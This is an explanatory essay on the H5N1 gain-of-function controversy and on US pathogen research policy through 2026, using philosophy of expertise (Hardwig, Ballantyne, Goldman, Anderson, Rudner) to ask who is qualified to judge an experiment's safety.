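# Who is qualified to judge the safety of a scientific experiment, and why experts and the public disagree about the risk

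## The question and the pathogen experiments behind it

Some scientific experiments could harm people who have no part in them. If a researcher catches a dangerous virus at work and passes it on, people who had never heard of the experiment may die. Scientists who do such work often say that their critics lack the expertise to judge it, and many members of the public stay worried after experts have called the work safe. People therefore disagree about how dangerous an experiment is and who is entitled to judge it. Both disagreements became public in late 2011, over two studies of bird flu.

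### The two bird flu studies

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that kills poultry and wild birds and rarely infects people. By early 2012, 344 of 583 people hospitalized with confirmed infections had died, though scientists disputed whether milder cases were going uncounted. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could. Two teams set out to learn how the virus would have to change to spread that way, so that health officials could watch for the same changes in nature. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, paid for both studies.

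Before the journals *Science* and *Nature* published the results, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board is a panel of outside advisers from biology, medicine, national security and law. Its members spent more than five weeks on the papers and exchanged hundreds of emails, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November 2011 they unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It was the first time the board had recommended such a restriction since it began meeting in 2005. The members said in a statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that the possible harm to the public was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full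 publication.

Many virologists were angry. In PBS NewsHour's *Experts Weigh in on Bird Flu Research* (2012), Vincent Racaniello, a microbiologist at Columbia University, blamed the calls for a shutdown on "individuals who do not understand the science or the reasons for doing the experiments." He said most virologists thought the experiments should proceed, and that the exceptions were people who did not understand the science and a "bioterror community" whom the government paid to sit in offices and tell scientists what to do. He also made two claims that others could check, saying that laboratories had handled dangerous microbes under the same precautions for years without a disaster and that the ferret virus had little chance of spreading among people.

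Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, answered the same questions by criticizing the process rather than his opponents' competence. He said a worker might catch the virus and infect others, or a disgruntled employee might release it on purpose, and he thought both had precedents. Yet he said projects of this kind had gone ahead without a review of their risks against their benefits. He wanted each project to require the highest level of containment and approval by a national or international body.

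Racaniello's description does not fit the biosecurity board, because some of the people who contributed to its statement understood the experiments and were still alarmed by them. The signatories included working microbiologists, among them Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan. The statement also credits a substantial contribution to Robert Webster, a virologist who had sat on the NIH panel that made this line of flu research a priority.

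Critics of the research questioned credentials too. At a public panel in New York in early 2012, Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher and board member, challenged Peter Palese, a noted flu scientist who had just published a paper calling the fears overblown. Osterholm told him, "You do not represent the mainstream of influenzologists" on this issue. A journalist later confirmed that wording from a tape. Scientific American's *Schism over H5N1 Avian Flu Research Leaks Out* had first reported a harsher version that wasn't limited to this issue. Osterholm added that many of the world's best flu experts agreed with him, and Racaniello said afterwards that all the virologists he knew thought differently, so each man was inferring a consensus from the people he had talked to.

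The board then changed its mind. In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva, most of them academic flu researchers, and they favoured full publication. In late March the biosecurity board read revised manuscripts, questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, and voted again. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which described the milder virus, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term and might help officials track the virus in the wild. NIH director Francis Collins had also told members that legal obstacles prevented quickly sharing the details with approved scientists only, so they had to choose between full publication and none. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, had seen no new data that made the virus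 look less dangerous.

Osterholm, another dissenter, complained to the NIH in a letter that soon leaked. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports his argument that the specialists who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research and stood to gain or lose by the outcome. He asked for experts with no stake in it. Amy Patterson, the NIH official who ran the board's meetings, replied that nobody had drawn up the agenda to favour one result and that its only aim was "a rigorous scientific discussion", according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, admitted it had crossed his mind that he might offend the agency that funds board members' research, but said he followed his conscience. Osterholm's objection is a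 problem for anyone who wants to leave such judgements to specialists, because the people who know most about an experiment are often those whose careers depend on it.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of this quarrel was confused because the participants were simultaneously arguing about who may comment on an experiment, whose judgement should count as evidence about it, and who should decide whether it goes ahead.

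Commenting on an experiment's safety requires the least expertise. Carl Zimmer, a science journalist, told PBS NewsHour that the debate about danger should have taken place when the teams applied for their grants, not when they were ready to publish. He didn't need to know virology to say this. The biosecurity board made the same point in its March findings, and the US government adopted an early-review policy the same week.

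Evidence is different, because some people do know more than others, though only about particular things. Influenza virologists can judge whether a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread between people, while people who study accidents can judge how often laboratory workers infect themselves. Whether a hostile group could repeat the work depends on its skills and intentions, which security analysts study. Field workers in affected countries are best placed to judge whether the results would help anyone control bird flu on farms, and Osterholm complained in his letter that the board had heard from none of them. No single specialist can answer all these questions, so the claim that "the experts say it is safe" is incomplete unless it specifies which experts and which risks they mean.

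The biosecurity board had no legal power over the papers. It gave advice, the US health secretary accepted its revised advice in April 2012, and the journals' editors published the papers. Someone in that chain had to decide how much danger was worth accepting for how much knowledge, and expertise in virology does not answer that question. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, argues that experts can clarify the question of how much risk a society should bear but cannot settle it.

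The right answer can differ for each question. A person may consistently hold that anyone can comment, that virologists' opinions should weigh most on how a virus behaves, and that elected officials should make the decision. Another may hold that a committee of scientists should decide after hearing everyone. Even if critics do not understand the science, it does not follow that they should have no say. That conclusion needs a further argument that expertise in a field brings authority over it. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a leading critic of the research, thinks virologists often make this inference. In Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, he complained that virologists write articles as if they should settle the matter and the public should stay out, and that they had called him and other scientists unqualified.

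### Risk, knowledge and the vocabulary of laboratory safety

Risk depends on the probability of a harm and its size. Multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 of an accident that would kill a million people gives 100 expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 100 people every year, but few people would regard the two as alike. People can also agree about the probability and disagree about the size, or the reverse. Racaniello stressed how unlikely the ferret virus was to spread among humans, while the board stressed how terrible a pandemic would be. Scientists have since published conflicting estimates of the risk.

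Expertise also comes in two kinds. Basic scientific understanding is a general grasp of biology, probability and scientific method, enough to follow an argument about an experiment but not to do the research. Specialist knowledge is mastery of the experiment's own narrow field, such as influenza virology. Ebright, Osterholm and Lipsitch all have far more than basic understanding, but none of them is an influenza virologist by profession. The early dispute over H5N1 was therefore largely among scientists, some of whom accused others in neighbouring fields of not understanding the science. How well that accusation applies to the wider public is a separate question.

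"Gain-of-function research" became shorthand for the whole controversy. Taken literally, the term covers any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most such work is uncontroversial, and scientists use it to develop vaccines and viruses that attack cancer cells. The dispute is about the few experiments that could make a pathogen, a disease-causing microbe, more dangerous to people. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) say in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* that these make up a very small fraction of all biological research.

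The double meaning led to an argument at a US Senate hearing in July 2021. Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, China, and Anthony Fauci, who headed its infectious disease institute, insisted that it had not. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the argument to the definition. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that fell under a particular government review, and the NIH had ruled that this project did not. Because the two men were using the phrase differently, a better-informed public would not have resolved their disagreement.

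Dual-use research of concern, a related category, is research meant to do good whose results or materials could readily be misused to do serious harm. The word "readily" narrows the category, because almost any knowledge about disease could slightly help someone who wanted to hurt people.

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity means preventing theft or deliberate misuse. The board's first worry in 2011 was biosecurity. Its members feared they might be letting someone "put a recipe out there," as Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, said. Over the following years the argument shifted towards accidents. This changed whose knowledge was relevant, because terrorists' plans are secret but laboratory accidents leave records.

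Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for low-risk microbes and needs no special containment equipment. At level 2, staff wear lab coats and eye protection and work behind lockable, self-closing doors. Kawaoka's team worked at level 3, wearing two pairs of gloves, dedicated shoes and respirators with air filters. Level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola, and staff there may wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

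Both ferret studies took place at an enhanced form of level 3, and official experts disagreed about whether that was enough. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, reported that the Dutch advisory commission on genetic modification still thought enhanced level 3 appropriate for the Rotterdam work. Canada's public health agency had ruled that any H5N1 virus able to spread efficiently between humans belonged at level 4. Nobody knew whether the ferret viruses could spread that way, so the two rulings did not strictly contradict each other, but the Dutch commission was willing to accept level 3 despite the uncertainty.

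### From the 2012 pause to the 2026 policy

On 20 January 2012, a group of 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. In their letter, quoted in CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), they attributed the public debate to a "perceived fear" of an accidental release and assured readers that highly trained people had done the work in secure facilities. They promised to explain the benefits and precautions more clearly, treating the public's worry as something that explanation could resolve.

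The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. When 40 scientists ended it in January 2013, Kawaoka argued that the risk already existed in nature and that the real danger lay in not doing the research, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013). Teams with US government funding had to wait a little longer. That February, the health department issued rules requiring officials above the funding agency to approve such projects.

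Accidents reopened the debate in 2014. Staff at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax, vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured NIH storage room, and a laboratory mistakenly shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of these incidents involved pathogens that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but they happened at institutions among the most respected in the country. Lipsitch and others, calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group, urged a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks objectively. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were too unpredictable for such a calculation to be accurate. Hundreds of people signed each statement, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*.

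In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review procedure. Only four proposals went through that procedure in the next seven years, which Epstein says surprised people who had helped write the policy.

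Covid-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market, while others suspect a laboratory accident. Five years later, Epstein found no definitive evidence for either view. The pandemic turned an argument mostly among specialists into a subject of congressional hearings and election politics. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), who both defend gain-of-function research, conceded that events had confirmed some arguments on each side.

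A stricter US policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The office missed the deadline, to the dismay of critics of the research whom Reason (2025) interviewed. It approved the replacement on 20 July 2026. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) announced it eight days later in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calling it the first explicit federal prohibition on "dangerous gain-of-function research". The next day, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad definitions now label as dangerous some research that trained professionals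 had carried out under strict safety rules, and that stopping it would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

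## Arguments for and against requiring expertise

An argument for expertise may justify requiring it of people who decide whether an experiment goes ahead but not of people who comment on it, or the reverse. Applying each argument to the same case makes the difference easier to see.

Suppose a virologist wants to find out whether a strain of bird flu could start spreading between mammals. She says that her laboratory can contain the virus and that it would probably spread poorly among people if it escaped. An epidemiologist, who studies how outbreaks grow, thinks the virologist underestimates both the chance of an escape and the number of people the virus could infect. Both are competent and honest. The local newspaper reports their disagreement to readers who understand basic science but have no specialist knowledge.

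### Relying on people who know more

People believe far more than they could ever check for themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may have good reason to think that an expert has properly done research that she could neither do nor judge herself. Believing the expert is then more sensible than trusting her own guess, even after a few evenings of reading. Hardwig thought that even a patient who gets conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and make his own diagnosis.

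Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data. Many contributors to such a paper do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig accepted that laypeople can still object, and that one of them might raise a devastating objection. But he argued that only someone with the expert's training could tell whether it was devastating, so in such a conversation "the final court of rational appeal belongs solely to one party." He also thought a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Osterholm raised this kind of objection when he complained that the biosecurity board had heard from specialists with a stake in its decision, and people could understand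 his complaint without knowing virology.

Hardwig's advice is of limited help to the newspaper's readers. He recommended suspending belief when experts disagree and a layperson has no way to rank them. The readers should therefore not try to settle the virology themselves, but they have no reason to prefer the virologist either. Hardwig also confined his argument to claims that evidence can support, and evidence alone cannot settle whether some piece of knowledge is worth a given danger. He made a good case about what to treat as evidence, but it has little bearing on who should comment or decide.

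### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, and he accused the medical establishment of fraud when its studies found otherwise. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) treats Pauling as a prime example of a trespasser, an expert who judges questions in a field where he lacks competence.

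Ballantyne thinks an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who realizes he lacks either has a reason to become less confident, unless he has a defence. He might know that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology. He might have conclusive evidence of his own, or skills that carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom work, and he cites psychological research on whether skills carry over. In one study, middle school students were given ordinary arithmetic problems along with a question that asked how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters of them answered with a number. They applied arithmetic to a question it could not answer, and a distinguished scientist can misapply his skills in the same way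 in an unfamiliar field.

The objection to experts judging matters outside their field applies to virologists as much as to epidemiologists. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. How likely an experiment is to start a pandemic is a clear example, since virology covers only part of the question. A virologist who confidently declares the whole experiment safe is therefore also making judgments that belong to several other fields.

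Ballantyne's remedies are to learn the other field, to work with people who know it, or to make narrower claims. To make a narrower claim, the epidemiologist could say that if this virus spread between people as easily as seasonal flu, an escape would spread faster than the local health department could contain it, and let the virologist judge whether it would spread that easily. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions on questions beyond one's competence, but thinks it can be perfectly proper to investigate them. He is writing here about scholars, not the general public. His argument supports a panel with several kinds of expert rather than leaving the matter to virologists.

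Calling outsiders trespassers also assumes that someone has drawn the boundaries between fields fairly. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a blog post criticizing Ballantyne, raises the question of who gets to draw them. If virologists treat the safety of virology as a branch of virology, anyone else who judges it is a trespasser by definition. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders' skills and evidence can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they add that an outsider also needs a good sense of whom to defer to and has to take the field's existing debate very seriously. An epidemiologist comes closer to meeting that condition if he has studied the virologists' replies to his last article.

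### The virologists' statement of 2023

In January 2023, 156 virologists made their case in three journals of the American Society for Microbiology, some of which they edited. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023) complained that a "small but vocal group" had mixed up fair questions about laboratory safety with uncertainty about the origin of Covid-19. The virologists wrote that this had confused the public and often led to "ill-informed condemnation of virology." The statement came out the day before the biosecurity board met to discuss draft recommendations, according to Medical Xpress' *Virologists call for rational discourse on gain of function research* (2023).

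Much of the statement is explanatory. It lists 23 viral diseases for which research has delivered vaccines or drugs, and describes the layers of review that an experiment already has to pass. It accepts that some experiments carry risks greater than their benefits and that someone must be able to prevent them. Near the end, it argues that because the science is complex, such decisions "should not be legislated", and that scientists with the relevant expertise should make them, with oversight from Congress.

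The virologists wanted scientists to make the decision because the subject is complex, though they were not telling critics to be quiet. Complexity is too weak a reason to leave the decision to scientists. It is a reason for legislators to listen carefully to virologists before voting, and legislatures often make laws about complicated things, such as drug safety and nuclear power, after taking expert advice. The virologists could have argued instead that laws are blunt and slow to change, so one badly worded definition may halt harmless work for years. The ASM made a similar complaint about the definitions in the 2026 policy. But this is an argument against writing technical details into law, and letting a regulator set those details would address it as well as letting virologists set them.

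David Bahry, a biologist at Carleton University, replied in one of the same journals with *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023). He accused Goodrum and colleagues of defending risky experiments by pointing to safe ones. Their table of useful gain-of-function work included a Covid-19 vaccine made from a virus that cannot replicate, and Bahry wrote that "there was never any concern of a Johnson & Johnson pandemic." He added that none of the experiments in the table that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to an approved product. He thought the main benefit of such work was basic knowledge, which sometimes proves useful unpredictably, and that scientists who believe this justifies the risk should tell the public so. Readers need basic scientific understanding to follow Bahry's objection, and a newspaper reader could have raised most of it.

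### Kinds of expertise

Goodrum and colleagues did not say which expertise is "relevant". A classification by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans helps. It starts with the knowledge that anyone can pick up: facts short enough to print on a beer mat, then popular science, then research papers. Collins and Evans warn that the papers can mislead readers outside the field, who cannot tell which ones the specialists take seriously. They think specialist knowledge comes from spending time among specialists.

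People can acquire two kinds of expertise in a field. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work, and interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently about that work without being able to do it. The sociologist Harry Collins gained interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and researchers have since run experiments on whether people with this kind of expertise can pass for specialists.

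In the imagined case, the virologist has contributory expertise in influenza, and the epidemiologist has contributory expertise in the spread of disease. If the epidemiologist has worked alongside flu laboratories for years, he may also have interactional expertise in virology. It would then be false to say that he does not understand the science, even though he has never grown a virus. The virologist may or may not have the same grasp of epidemiology. The technician who looks after the ferrets also has expertise, because he knows which safety rules people skip when they are tired.

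Collins and Evans insist that people can have contributory expertise without credentials. They cite another sociologist, Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident reached their hills in 1986. The farmers knew how their flocks grazed and how the local land varied, but government scientists ignored this knowledge when they gave advice.

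Collins and Evans would let only people with contributory or interactional expertise in a relevant subject help work out technical facts. Citizens could then take part as citizens in deciding what to do, with experts given no extra say. The two stages are harder to separate in practice, because the way someone poses a technical question can favour one decision. Asking "Can this laboratory contain the virus?" leads to a different discussion from asking "Is there a safer way to learn the same thing?", and an outsider may be the first to ask the second question.

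### Judging the argument instead of the speaker

An argument from probability theory gives outsiders more room. An expert's opinion counts as evidence because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts tend to believe what good arguments support. The expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists. Once a listener has the whole argument and can judge it, the belief has nothing left to add. Argument, as the slogan goes, "screens off" authority. In symbols, with the upright bar meaning "given":

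P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Someone without expertise can sometimes correct an expert's claim about risk. Suppose a virologist tells a newspaper that a laboratory like hers has a one in 1,000 chance of an escape each year, and that the chance is therefore still one in 1,000 if ten such laboratories work for ten years. A retired accountant writes in to point out that this makes 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one escape is nearly one in ten. The accountant is right (it is about 9.5%, if the escapes are independent). Because readers can do the sum themselves, it doesn't matter that she knows no virology, what reputation the virologist has, or whether the virologist wants a grant or the accountant dislikes the university.

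This condition is hard to meet, though, because a listener must have the entire argument and be able to judge every step. When the virologist says that a result in ferrets probably would not carry over to people, she draws on years of experience that she cannot fully put into words. She is also more likely than the accountant to know of contrary results, so her authority still counts on that question. Hardwig admitted that he could understand studies of how the media affect voters and still not be competent to judge their merits. Many readers of scientific arguments are in the same position without knowing it.

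Screening off concerns evidence, but it also bears on who should be allowed to comment. A rule that only people with credentials may comment would have excluded the accountant, and nobody could have known her letter was worth reading without reading it.

### Choosing between two experts

Readers who cannot judge the arguments themselves have to decide which experts to trust. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. For Goldman, a real expert has substantially more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can work out answers to new questions in it. Someone may have a reputation for expertise without meeting this definition. Goldman thought Hardwig had made trust in experts look blind, and he proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts.

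Even if the newspaper's readers can't assess the virology, they can notice whether the epidemiologist and the virologist answer each other's points. This is only modest evidence, because a quick debater can be wrong. Readers can also count how many other experts agree with each side. They can find out what people who know the field think of both scientists, and degrees, posts and prizes are a rough record of those opinions. Finally, they can look for interests and biases and check each scientist's track record.

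Non-experts can often check an expert's track record, because many expert claims become easy to check with time. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day, even though only an astronomer could have predicted it. In the imagined case, neither scientist has a record of predicting pandemics that start in laboratories, so readers would have to rely on smaller predictions, such as whether the virologist's laboratory had as few accidents last year as she said it would.

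It is hard to know how much weight to give the number of experts on each side. *Statement in Support of: "Virology under the Microscope"* (Speck, Mackenzie and colleagues, April 2023) added dozens of names to the virologists' side. Goldman argued that if someone would agree with a leader whatever the leader said, that person's agreement adds no evidence to the leader's own view. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. For instance, if a follower chose her leader carefully, her choice is evidence about the leader. Even so, a hundred signatures from one profession are weaker evidence than a hundred from people in different fields with different interests at stake.

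### How a personal stake weakens testimony

Interests are the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to illustrate with numbers. Suppose readers start out 90% confident that the experiment is safe. Of 1,000 experiments like it, they would expect 900 to be safe and 100 to be dangerous. A retired safety inspector with nothing at stake examines all of them. He says "safe" for 90% of the safe ones and, by mistake, for 10% of the dangerous ones. That makes 810 correct assurances and 10 wrong ones, so when he calls an experiment safe, the chance that he is right is 810 in 820, or about 99%.

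The virologist's career depends on such work. Suppose she says "safe" for 95% of the safe experiments and 60% of the dangerous ones. If 900 of 1,000 experiments are safe, she gives 855 correct assurances and 60 wrong ones, so her assurance raises the readers' confidence only from 90% to about 93%. This can happen even if she is honest. Her assurance is weak evidence because she would probably have given it even if the experiment had been dangerous.

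Under Bayes's theorem, the odds that a claim is true after hearing testimony are the starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds of safety start at 9 to 1. The inspector is nine times more likely to say "safe" when the experiment is safe than when it is not (90% against 10%), which raises the starting odds to 81 to 1. The virologist is only about 1.6 times more likely to do so (95% against 60%), which raises the starting odds to about 14 to 1. The same rule covers warnings, and the table gives the readers' confidence that the experiment is safe after each kind of testimony.

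| What the expert says | Inspector with no stake | Virologist with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 99% | 93% |
| "Dangerous" | 50% | 53% |

The virologist's warning is almost as strong evidence as the inspector's, because she rarely gives one against her own interest. Readers who learn of her stake should discount her reassurances much more than her warnings. For a critic with a stake in finding danger, they should discount the warnings more. If the epidemiologist has built his reputation on warning about laboratories, he might say "dangerous" for 95% of the dangerous experiments and for 60% of the safe ones. His warning would lower readers' confidence that an experiment is safe only from 90% to 85%.

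These error rates are invented, and in real disputes nobody knows them. With these rates, five experts like the virologist would count for as much as one inspector if their mistakes were independent, but people who share an employer and training seldom make independent mistakes. Still, the virologist's word raised the readers' confidence slightly, so a stake justifies discounting testimony but not ignoring it. She can also regain the credibility she loses because of her stake by giving an argument that others can check.

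### Anderson's criteria for citizens

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson considered whole electorates rather than a single novice making a choice, as Goldman did. Their governments rely on science that most voters cannot assess, but she argued that voters with a high school education can still judge whom to trust by searching the web.

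Laypeople deciding which scientists to trust should first consider expertise, which Anderson ranks from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and then leaders in the field. They should then consider honesty. Conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading statistics and misrepresenting opponents all count against a scientist. So does failing to show what she calls epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other researchers by sharing data, submitting to peer review and responding to criticism. Anderson imagines someone who denies that any transitional fossils exist, hears a palaeontologist list a series leading to modern whales, and repeats the denial. An onlooker who knows nothing about fossils can see that this person has not responded to the evidence.

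The last step is to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts. Citizens should accept a consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent, and suspend judgement until there is one. For climate change, Anderson's main example, all the signs indicated a consensus. One survey she cites found that 75% of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, while the other 25% took no position.

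Anderson's criteria are harder to apply to the dispute over the bird flu experiment. The virologist ranks near the top of Anderson's scale on how the virus behaves, where the epidemiologist is an outsider with useful skills. Their positions are reversed on how far an outbreak would spread. The virologist loses some credibility because she has a stake in the work. She would lose more if the epidemiologist pointed out that her laboratory's clean record covers only the infections that staff noticed, and she just repeated that the record is clean. But there is no consensus on the overall danger, so Anderson advises suspending judgement, which a funding agency cannot do because it has to approve or refuse the experiment. The agency can still learn from Anderson's criteria that the experts really are divided, and that it should distrust anyone who presents one side's view as established science.

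One of Anderson's warning signs is poorly suited to judging the safety of experiments. Anderson counts it against scientists if they go to the press or politicians before making their case to other experts. This helps identify cranks, but it would also count against a laboratory worker who tells a newspaper about an accident the laboratory has hidden. Some philosophers doubt that novices can use such criteria reliably, since it can take expertise to tell a real answer from an evasive one. The Reuters Institute (2026), which studies journalism, nonetheless includes Anderson's criteria in a discussion of how journalists can decide whom to trust.

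### How much evidence is enough

Even a perfectly trustworthy expert has to decide when the evidence is good enough to call something safe. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this is partly a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

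Suppose a virologist and an epidemiologist agree that an experiment has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a serious outbreak, but only the virologist considers that safe. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which further scientific research would not settle. A reader told only that "the expert says it is safe" cannot separate the virologist's estimate of the risk from her opinion that the risk is acceptable.

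Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the choice to others. The virologist would do better to say "one in 100,000" than "safe", but she still has to make a value judgment about whether her evidence is good enough to support that number. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, extended Rudner's point to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. When a laboratory worker develops a mild fever, for example, someone has to decide whether to record it as a possible infection. Recording every fever produces false alarms, but ignoring mild ones means missing real infections, and knowledge of viruses is not enough to decide which error is worse.

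Douglas's *Science, Values, and Citizens* describes science as a continuing process of gathering and debating evidence rather than a simple store of facts. If that is right, outsiders can usefully ask how scientists made their choices in that process. Anderson holds that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements. This is a strong objection to letting specialists decide alone, but it does not weaken the virologist's evidence or give laypeople authority over the virology.

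### The people exposed to the risk

Laboratory workers accept some danger as part of the job, and volunteers in drug trials sign consent forms, but an escaped virus could harm people who never agreed to the risk. The New Atlantis credits this point to a 2015 paper by Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson, who wanted to extend the ethical rules for research on human subjects to experiments that carry this risk. One of those rules requires that no other method could produce the same benefit. Bahry concluded that "a public facing risk must have a say in those risks."

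The argument that people exposed to a risk should have a say is about who decides, since being in danger doesn't make anyone better informed. An airline passenger wants to land safely but doesn't thereby know how to fly the plane. People have to exercise that say through representatives, either elected officials or ordinary members of review committees, because if everyone had to consent, one refusal could stop any experiment or power station. Goodrum and colleagues point out that US biosafety committees already include people from the local community.

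Representing the people at risk raises two difficulties. First, they include people who might die in a natural pandemic for lack of a vaccine, so supporters of the experiment can also appeal to their interests. Second, Congress can represent American voters, but if a virus escaped in the United States and caused a pandemic, most of the people it reached would live in other countries.

### The costs of speaking and of silence

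People who speak outside their expertise can do harm. Pauling's vitamin claims misled people who trusted him as a double Nobel laureate. Ballantyne notes that genuine experts may have to spend scarce time and money refuting such mistakes, and that vitamin makers financed Pauling's campaign and grew rich. Goodrum and colleagues feared a worse harm, that unfounded accusations about Wuhan would damage the partnerships between American and Chinese scientists that help detect new outbreaks early.

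Yet if outsiders stay silent, experts' mistakes can last longer, and Bahry thinks this happened with Covid-19. In February 2020 a group of scientists wrote to *The Lancet*, a medical journal, dismissing talk of a laboratory origin as "conspiracy theories". The letter's organizer had funded the Wuhan Institute of Virology and worked closely with it. The next month, other scientists, who had privately discussed their own suspicions of a laboratory origin, wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they found no laboratory-based scenario plausible. For a time Facebook removed posts suggesting that a laboratory had modified the virus. In spring 2021 the head of the World Health Organization said that his own investigators had not examined the laboratory theory thoroughly enough. That spring a group of respected scientists also wrote to *Science* that natural and laboratory origins both remained possible,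 as journalists and a few dissenting scientists had been saying for months.

Bahry's criticism is that scientists treated the question of whether the virus came from a laboratory as closed when it was still open, and this holds even if the virus had a natural origin. Goodrum and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most virologists had been open-minded about the question. Bahry answered that scientists who want the public's trust should admit their errors instead of denying what everyone remembers. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, uses psychological studies to argue that experts are prone to much the same biases as novices. If so, specialists need critics who do not share their training and their hopes.

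Outsiders' mistakes are easier to correct than specialists' mistakes. When an outsider says something false in public, specialists have the knowledge to answer well. When specialists are wrong and outsiders keep quiet, only other specialists can correct them, and these may share the mistake or depend on the same funder. This is a good reason to let anyone comment, but not to believe everyone who does. A newspaper would be wrong, for example, to give a crank as much space as a well-informed critic.

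## Calculations of how dangerous an experiment is

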